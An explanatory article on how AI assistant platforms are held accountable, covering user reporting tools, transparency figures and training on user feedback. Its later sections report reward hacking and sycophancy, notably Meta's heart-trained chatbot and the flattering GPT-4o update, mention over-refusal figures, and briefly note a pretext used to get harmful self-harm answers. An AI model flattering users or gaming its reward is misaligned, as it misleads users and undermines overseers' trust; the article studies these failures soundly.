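# How platforms are held accountable for what generative AI assistants say

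## What does it mean for a platform to answer for what its assistant says?

A generative AI assistant is a product that uses a model to generate answers in text, speech or images. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok are among the best known. People ask them about the news, the law and their own health, and some of the answers are wrong, badly sourced or dangerous. An assistant's platform is the company that offers it to the public, whether or not that company built the model. Holding a platform accountable means making it explain its conduct to someone who can judge the explanation and act on it. This definition does not require the assistant's later answers to improve.

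### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" loosely means good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition.

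The consequences only have to be possible, but without that possibility the actor is volunteering information rather than being held to account. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still expose a failure to a parliament that can. Bovens considers transparency alone insufficient for accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A company's blog post about a faulty update therefore counts as accountability only if somebody is in a position to press the company on it.

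*LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on language models, keeps this relation and makes the standards for judging conduct a separate element. It also calls for correction and redress when harm occurs. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats improving the system as a key outcome. Bovens's definition does not require improvement, so a platform can satisfy it by explaining itself, receiving a harsh judgement and paying a fine while its assistant keeps giving the same bad answer.

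Four mechanisms can bring a platform to account, with varying force.

Users can rate an answer, usually with a thumbs up or down, or report it as harmful, illegal or seriously wrong. This feedback may be useful to the company, but it is a weak form of accountability because neither step by itself obliges the company to explain anything.

Auditors independent of the platform test the assistant systematically against a stated standard. Diakopoulos notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit does not guarantee accountability, because some forum still has to understand and use the information it produces.

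Internal oversight consists of the company's own tests, approvals, committees and monitoring, so the actor and the forum work for the same company. According to Diakopoulos, the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the reviewing unit has.

Redress is a remedy, such as correction, removal or compensation, for a person harmed by an answer. The person can seek it from the platform or in court. A court fits Bovens's definition most fully because it can demand an explanation and impose consequences, but it usually acts late and for one claimant at a time.

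Regulators can make any of these mechanisms compulsory, for instance by requiring a complaints channel or an outside audit, and can penalise companies that do not comply. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that no single mechanism is enough and that companies, markets, civil society and governments all have a role.

### How an answer differs from a post

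Much of the existing practice of platform accountability developed around social media, where users write the posts and the company hosts and ranks them. With an assistant, the company's own system writes the answer. The company may blame the user's question or a source the system found, but it cannot say that a customer wrote the text.

Posts also tend to have many readers who can flag them, while most assistant conversations have only one. Grok's public replies on the social network X are an exception. Christakis observes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that chatbots feel private, although nothing like professional secrecy governs them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered what people discuss with a chatbot to be sensitive or very sensitive, a larger share than for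 emails or posts on social media. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed their health with ChatGPT. So the person who receives a wrong medical answer may be the only one who sees it.

Privacy protections also limit what the company can see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how internal privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce faults, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback. A user's report can therefore both alert the company to a fault and give engineers a conversation to examine.

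The same question can produce a good answer now and a bad one a minute later, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes researchers asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. This variation makes individual complaints hard to confirm, and one correct answer after a supposed repair is little evidence that the repair worked.

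Outsiders have less information about AI assistants than about social media, where companies now routinely publish counts of harmful content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* calls for AI companies to do the same.

### The chain from fault to fix

Whichever mechanism is at work, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the fault. This is harder than it sounds, because people often ask an assistant precisely when they do not know the answer.
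2. The company learns of it. Some users just close the window, and the complaints that do arrive can look like ordinary grumbling. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) concedes that early complaints about its coding tool were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.
3. The company finds the cause, which may lie in the model, its instructions, the pages it searched or the software that runs it. One of the bugs in the coding tool took Anthropic more than a week to trace.
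4. The company changes something.
5. It checks the change, by repeating the questions that failed, trying others like them and watching what happens in ordinary use. During its 2025 faults Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality*, stayed on "monitoring" for five days after the company had deployed its remedies.

If any step fails, the process stops. If each step succeeded eight times in ten, independently of the others, only about a third of faults would reach a checked repair. The check also goes out of date quickly. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out that companies revise their leading models without announcing a schedule, and a later revision can bring an old fault back.

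### What a company can change

The quickest remedy is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the platform places ahead of the user's words. An edit can reach users within hours. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI made one late on a Sunday night to curb flattery in ChatGPT. But small edits can have large side effects. Four days after adding a line that limited the length of answers, Anthropic removed it after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one measure.

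A filter is a separate program that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything that matches its rules. It does not change the model itself. Adding a name to a block list can take minutes, but building a filter that recognises a whole class of requests takes longer.

Many assistants also search the web or a database and write their answers from what they find. The platform can drop an unreliable site or give more weight to a better one, and the change takes effect once the search system updates. This doesn't affect answers the assistant gives without searching.

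If a new version of the model causes a problem, the company can return to an earlier one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this in the flattery case. Going back also restores the earlier version's faults and loses any improvements in the new one.

Further training is the slowest of the five options, generally taking weeks or months, and the only one that produces a new model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

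### Training and reward signals

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It learns grammar and a great deal of common knowledge this way, but it can still get rare facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. For example, no pattern in the text would let it work out a person's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

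Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. As OpenAI describes its own process, the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores, called reward signals, usually cover several things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much each one counts.

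That weighting can determine which answers training favors. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, mostly wrong answer to the same question scores 0.3 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 80% of the total and approval the rest, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.42. If correctness makes up only 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58, and training pushes the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to sacrifice truth or users' interests in order to agree with or flatter them. Real systems are more complicated than a weighted sum of two numbers, but the trade-off is the same.

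Training of this kind shifts the odds across a vast range of possible answers. It is a poor tool for deleting one false sentence.

### What counts as a better answer

Output quality has several parts, and an answer can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is whether the claims are true, and sourcing is whether the cited pages exist and support them. The medical test that *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes scores completeness separately, because a correct reply may leave out a key step or risk. Safety has its own measures, such as the share of answers that break no content rule, and so does sycophancy. Journalists scored more than 3,000 answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* and found serious sourcing problems in a third and major accuracy problems in a fifth. A single error rate would have hidden that difference.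 Error rates also depend on the test used, and OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a public document on the model's safety tests, states that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use.

Refusals complicate this because the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the news study lists refusing a legitimate question as a fault in itself, yet a refusal never counts as a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 100 questions and the platform tries two ways of making it refuse more often.

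| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 40 |
| A filter blocks half the questions at random | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% | 20 |
| The model refuses 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong | 65 | 15 | 20 | 19% | 50 |

Both changes halve the number of wrong answers, and neither improves the answers that the assistant still gives. The filter only makes the product less useful, but the selective refusals help users, who lose five right answers and avoid 15 wrong ones. The last column follows the index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides the result by the total number of questions, including those refused, so an assistant that refused everything would score zero.

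Real models that get similar shares of questions right can differ widely in how often they are wrong, because some decline to answer more often. OpenAI reported that, on a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found two smaller models that were each right 38.8% of the time, but one was wrong on 30% of questions and the other, which declined less often, on nearly 59%.

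Developers can adjust this behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did so by rewarding models in training for saying "I don't know". The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For a three-point penalty, that is 75%. A wrong answer about drug doses should carry a larger penalty than one about film trivia. A fair comparison of two assistants, or of one assistant at two dates, has to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals side by side.

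### How strong is the evidence that answers improved?

One well-documented bad answer is enough to prove that a fault existed, but proving that an accountability mechanism improved later answers requires more evidence, because assistants change all the time for other reasons. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to evaluation, describes evaluation as examining both what changed and how much of the change was due to the intervention. That requires some estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. The guide's *Test and Learn Annex* describes the usual basis for this estimate, a comparison group or period that the intervention did not affect.

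The strongest design is a randomised test on live users, in which the platform gives the changed assistant to a random share of users and the old one to the rest. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale*, What Works Growth's five-level ranking of research designs, reserves the top level for randomised studies. For assistants, such a test generally needs the platform's cooperation. Its value also depends on what it measures, since a test that records whether users like the answers can miss that the answers flatter them.

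The next method is a re-test with a comparison company. Auditors tell one platform about its faults, then repeat the audit on that platform and on another that they did not tell. Suppose the first platform's wrong answers fall from 30% to 18% and the second's from 28% to 22%. The second improved by six points without being told of its faults, so the audit might explain only about six of the first platform's 12 points of improvement. What Works Growth places before-and-after studies with a well-matched comparison group at level 3. The match is never perfect, since the two companies may have had different updates under way. Auditors also need to ask each question several times, because random variation in the answers can look like progress.

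A simple before-and-after comparison sits at level 1. In the same example it would credit the audit with all 12 points.

A company's statement that it has fixed a fault is not on the scale, and is the weakest evidence of improvement. It can still be the best source on causes, because outsiders rarely see the instructions, training data or software involved. OpenAI's account of the flattery and Anthropic's account of its 2025 bugs both identify changes that went wrong and give the dates the companies reversed them, but neither includes measurements of the answers users received before and after.

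## What happens when a user rates or reports an answer?

Users usually rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath it. They start a report from one of these buttons, a menu or a separate web form, depending on the product.

### From the button to the company

ChatGPT users report an answer through the same thumbs-down button they use to dislike it. After tapping it, they choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", and follow the prompts. OpenAI also accepts reports through a web form. Its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources in future answers. A user's report could therefore directly affect later answers, though OpenAI does not commit to taking either step.

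OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, takes more effort than a click. OpenAI asks for a link to the content where one exists, and asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why in detail, naming the law if possible. Without enough information, it may not be able to act. The person who files the report should get confirmation that it arrived. If OpenAI acts on a breach of its policies, it notifies the content's owner. This suits shared conversations and custom chatbots, which usually belong to another user. But if someone reports an answer ChatGPT gave in their own conversation, there is no other owner to notify, and OpenAI does not promise to tell them what it decided.

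Google gives Gemini users several ways to report an answer. Someone who spots an invented fact should click the thumbs-down, according to Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a "Report a problem" form in the help panel, with a text box and an optional screenshot. For legal complaints, the user opens a menu under the answer, selects "Report legal issue" and picks a reason. A person who finds a false and damaging claim about themselves could reasonably choose any of these.

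Rating or reporting an answer can also send the company the conversation and any documents the assistant used. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic may use the feedback for research and model training after removing the link to the user's ID. By default, it does not train on business customers' conversations unless users send them as feedback. At Google, trained reviewers read Gemini feedback along with the associated conversation. In Gemini's version for office software, a report also includes any documents and emails that the assistant used as context, according to Google.

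Engineers often need the full conversation to reproduce a fault. But this means someone who has spent an hour asking about an illness has to hand over all of it to complain about one line. Removing the user's identity reduces the loss of privacy but makes it harder for the company to reply.

### Why serious complaints can miss the thumbs

Few researchers have studied whether ordinary people can use feedback tools. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project between academics and the shopping site eBay. As of March 2025, eight of the products had no dedicated feedback tool, including AI features from Yelp, Tripadvisor and Walmart. The best-known assistants all had one, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Grok.

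The researchers recorded how each tool worked, from the wording of the buttons to whether users could withdraw feedback. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, evaluated 12 of the products, three each, against 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find the starting point. The researchers then built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it in video interviews. Each participant imagined a problem, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer, and showed how they would tell eBay about it.

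Participants readily chose the thumbs buttons when the imagined answer was merely unhelpful. When it seemed harmful, or when they thought something had broken, some instead looked in the menus for a reporting option or customer support. Others wanted to tell the chatbot, expecting a fuller exchange. Several thought the buttons only recorded a vote and did not realise that clicking one would open a form. A thumbs-down may also seem a trivial response to a dangerous answer, although it is the first step in reporting a safety concern within ChatGPT.

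Frik and colleagues tried a more prominent alternative, a flag next to the thumbs, but some participants could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. They therefore recommend keeping the thumbs for every kind of feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu, where people with serious complaints tended to look.

When companies' feedback forms listed problems to choose from, the lists always covered the quality of the answer, such as its relevance, accuracy and tone. Only some lists mentioned harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put them one level down in the menu or on a separate reporting path. One likely reason is that many companies had only slightly adapted general forms for rating a product or reporting a bug. If a form has no option for bias, the company's count of the options chosen will show no complaints about bias, however many users encountered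 it.

Adding the missing options helps only if people understand them. Participants mostly read "unsafe" as physical danger and rarely thought of online harassment. Some were unsure how "Stereotyping or bias" could apply to a shopping feature, and many doubted they could recognise a breach of copyright or privacy law. Frik and colleagues suggest combining categories under plainer labels such as "Offensive or biased". This is easier for users, but the company must then work out from the comments whether they meant offensive or biased.

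Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback or who would see it. Where there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in some products that click had already sent the vote. Some participants doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the fault. In their template, the researchers advise companies to thank users without promising a personal response. This is realistic for a service with millions of users, but it means users may get no explanation even when the form is well designed.

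The study shows how people can get lost but doesn't measure how many do. Its participants were 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70 who reacted to imagined faults in an eBay prototype, and many of the products were shopping or search features rather than assistants. eBay funded the research and employed all the expert evaluators and two of the four authors. The academics ran the user tests to limit bias. The researchers did not measure whether a better form leads to better answers.

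### How few signals arrive, and how skewed they are

People also react to answers in the next message they type. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with language models. They had another model sort the messages by whether the user expressed an opinion of the previous answer. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

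The researchers then read 200 of the messages themselves. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were follow-up questions, which might mean that the user found the answer useful or that it left something out. The model had sorted the positive and negative messages mostly accurately, but some of the complaints were unjustified because the user was objecting to a correct refusal.

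For every user who praised an answer, about 17 criticised one, and far more did neither. These figures do not measure the share of answers that were bad, because a user may complain about a good answer, accept a wrong one, or give up and close the window without sending a follow-up message. They also cover only typed messages, so they do not measure how often people use the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons.

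A user who types "that's wrong" into the chat has not filed a report. The assistant may apologise and try again, but the company will learn of the fault only if it analyses conversations for such remarks. Users may not know this. Some of Frik's participants expected to report a problem by telling the chatbot.

### The errors that nobody reports

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and other characteristics. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who answered a question about checking its output, about three-quarters said they checked it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online.

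This is encouraging, but people may overstate how careful they are, and those who check some answers may still accept most of them unchecked. The survey also doesn't show how often people found an error or told the company about it. Respondents who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with those who considered it useless. If the most enthusiastic users are also the least suspicious, many of the errors will reach people who are not looking for them.

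Some faults are hard for even a careful user to find. Checking a claim against another source can expose a false date, but it is less likely to reveal that the answer left out a drug interaction the user had never heard of. A made-up reference looks like a real one until someone tries to open it. Flattery is even harder to catch because the user best placed to report it is enjoying it. If an assistant tends to suggest lower salaries to women than to men, each user sees only one suggestion, which may look sensible. Finding that pattern requires comparing many conversations.

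Other people notice a fault but don't report it. They may doubt that reporting will help, or not want a stranger to read the conversation. Frik and colleagues found accessibility problems in existing tools, which could exclude some disabled users. Embarrassment is another obstacle for people who use an assistant as a companion. One user told Eom, Renner and Chinn (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026) that posting a screenshot of a conversation with an AI companion had brought harassment within two hours, and then death threats. Someone with that experience has reason to hesitate before showing a company an intimate conversation.

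### Whether anyone replies

Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few had tried to report harm and said they were met with deflection, blame or silence.

One participant said a companion had begun producing sexual content that no instruction would stop, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The same person described forums where a lead developer told people with similar problems that they must have said something to cause the problems, and where critical posts disappeared. Another said a Replika moderator sent a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. A third had filed a disability discrimination complaint with OpenAI after a safety feature changed the tone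 of a conversation, and had heard nothing for more than a month.

The researchers recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and chose not to verify participants' accounts, so the interviews cannot show how often companies behave this way. They do illustrate a difficulty particular to generated text. An answer depends partly on what the user typed, so a company can always suggest that the user provoked it. The user may struggle to prove otherwise, because asking the same thing again can produce a different answer.

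*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a more systematic test of the reporting process. In September 2025, researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. In some cases they got the model to answer by saying that the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one through OpenAI's web form and watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. The only reply came after seven days and did not identify the report it concerned or address the harmful answers.

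All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have handled them as a single case. The lack of a reply also does not prove that nobody read the reports or changed anything. CCDH did not ask the same questions again later to see whether the answers had changed. Still, the test shows that a worried child or parent using the same form might not have received even an acknowledgement.

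### What companies publish about reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish transparency figures, but neither company's page gives a total for users' reports about the assistant's answers, or the number that led to a change. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* leads with government requests for user data and with the 126,597 reports the company made to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. The most prominent figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) concern the company's decisions about its users, with 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals in the same period.

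Some counts of user reports exist because EU law requires them. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts each notice under the violation the user alleged, even when its reviewers decide that the content broke a different rule. It closes some notices without action because the reviewers find no violation. The figures cover ChatGPT together with other services, including a developer forum and a video generator. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude features that fall within the law's scope.

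These reports are about content that breaks the law or a company's rules, and an ordinary factual error may do neither. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI lists remedies such as closing an account, disabling the link to a shared conversation, removing a custom chatbot from its store and blocking a search result. Blocking a result could improve answers that would have relied on it, but the other remedies restrict what users can do or see and leave the model unchanged. A company could therefore report that it responded quickly to thousands of notices without showing that its assistant had become more accurate.

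### What user reports are good for

The best argument for reporting tools is that they can catch rare faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 100 million answers a day and a fault spoils 0.01% of them, or 10,000 answers. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen answers from that day would have only about a 10% chance of including even one bad answer. But if half the people who received a bad answer noticed, and one in a hundred of those reported it, the company would get 50 reports a day.

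Reports also come from people using the assistant in their own languages and situations, and cost the company little to collect. Frik and colleagues argue that audits and risk assessments are too complex and expensive to carry out continuously, whereas feedback keeps arriving. A company can still run automated tests every day, but those tests cover only the problems that somebody thought to include.

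In the same invented example, if users send another 100,000 thumbs-downs that day for other reasons, the 50 useful reports make up only about one in 2,000. The company would have little chance of finding them from the votes alone. A category and a sentence of explanation make the search much easier, but every extra question gives people another reason to abandon the form. Frik and colleagues recommend making everything after the initial vote optional, reasoning that a vote without details is better than none.

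Reporting also puts the burden on the wrong people. Users have to notice the fault, describe it and give up some privacy, usually without learning the outcome, while only the company can see patterns across reports and fix the product. Using ratings as reward signals in training adds another risk, because people may give high ratings to answers that please them.

User reports are a poor measure of how often an assistant is wrong, because the people who send them are not a random sample and many errors go unnoticed. A fall in reports after an update is also weak evidence of improvement, because the new version may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

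## Does training on user feedback make answers better?

Training on ratings can make people rate an assistant's answers more highly, but higher ratings don't show that the answers have become more accurate. The companies that have published live tests of such training mostly measured approval or use. Their results also show much about what else changes when approval becomes part of the reward signal.

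### How a reaction becomes a reward signal

Meta has published an unusually detailed description of training on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained experimental versions of its Meta AI chatbot partly on Love Reactions, the heart emojis that users can add to a message by pressing and holding it.

To choose a signal, the researchers first compared how well hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back.

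Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, and training produces huge numbers of new answers that no user will ever see, so the researchers needed a way to guess how users would have reacted. They built a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and trained it on a million messages from real conversations. Each message came with up to ten earlier turns and a label showing whether the user had added a heart. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the finished reward model scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

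It could also predict how popular a new version of the chatbot would be. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

The chatbot's model then wrote four answers to each prompt, reward models scored them, and the training made answers like the best one more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Besides the heart predictor, the researchers used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on the judgements of trained annotators. They trained three versions, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

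Finally, the researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. They also ran all three versions through Meta's internal tests.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 1,000 messages (live) | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Needless refusals | Messages containing "bye" |
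|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms because the starting rate was one heart per 1,000 messages. It amounts to about one extra heart per 3,600 messages. Nearly all messages still got no heart, and the test cannot show whether those answers improved.

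The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. Meta assigned users to versions at random, but the published calculation treats every message as independent. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger than reported. This matters more for the 9.7% result, whose published range of uncertainty already runs from under 1% to about 19%.

### What the chatbot lost

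The version with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score, 16% below the baseline. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Scores of this type are designed so that the gap between two answers' scores indicates how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. On that basis, the 0.25 gap here means they would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Unsafe answers also became slightly more common, although needless refusals fell slightly.

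The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They recommend using it alongside separate accuracy checks.

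Training on hearts also produced some odd behaviour. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot began saying goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the larger weight said goodbye over and over. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

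Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. An answer that sounds warmer but contains an extra mistake is harder to catch than something as obvious as repeated goodbyes, particularly if the live test counts only hearts.

The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. They suggest that a future system could count predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a charming but useless answer would get no credit for them.

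### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. On 2 May, OpenAI gave its early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

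It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery, because OpenAI did not report testing the same update without them and had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases. It is also unclear how new training on ratings was. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way before, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches models to behave.

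The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about changes in tone and style. Nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured it. Managers weighed the favourable results against the unease of a few testers and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

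The live test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. Users in the test mostly provided more of the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem.

After the full release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday.

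Users therefore helped expose the fault, and they had probably helped create it too. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. Willison called the flattery a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". A person who gives one pleasant answer a thumbs-up may still complain after a few days of constant praise. Public complaints also come with examples and reasons, which votes lack. OpenAI hasn't said which evidence persuaded it to act.

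OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these promises are about checking a model after training, but OpenAI also said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

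Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not describe the new method. It said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A single flattering answer is less likely to distort this measure, but people can also return to a product because they enjoy being flattered or have become attached to the product.

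### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on reactions

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to make conversations more engaging, so it had more reason than most to use people's reactions as a training reward.

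The team trained models to predict five things a user might do after a message: continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write a comment. It found the models too easy to exploit to use as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and named four biases.

| Bias | What happens in conversations | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
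| Delayed feedback | Users skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a useful clarifying question, then give one to the final answer | Prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common | Prefer flattery and farewells |
| Inconsistent ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images | Recognise the activity instead of judging the answer |
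| Confounding context | A user's mood or satisfaction earlier in the conversation affects the reaction | Score the earlier conversation instead of the latest answer |

Delayed feedback could directly affect accuracy. Suppose someone asks for the right dose of a medicine without giving the patient's age. A good assistant asks how old the patient is. If users rarely reward that question but often reward a confident answer, training on their reactions teaches the model to guess.

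The ending bias fits the goodbyes that Han and colleagues had observed, and Nie and colleagues themselves connect it with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

A failed release added to the team's caution. A reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but this win rate was only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%, and how regularly people used the characters barely changed. The model had become better at getting high scores without becoming more engaging. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

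Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, so that failure was not a clean test of user reactions. It does show a danger common to all reward models, which are reliable only for answers fairly similar to those in their training data. Heavy optimisation pushes the assistant towards unfamiliar answers, which the reward model may mistakenly score highly.

Nie and colleagues still use two of the predictors, which estimate whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up. These now have a weaker role, helping to rank several answers that the system generates to the same prompt. The top-ranked answers then become training examples. This method rewards the model less for exploiting quirks in users' behaviour.

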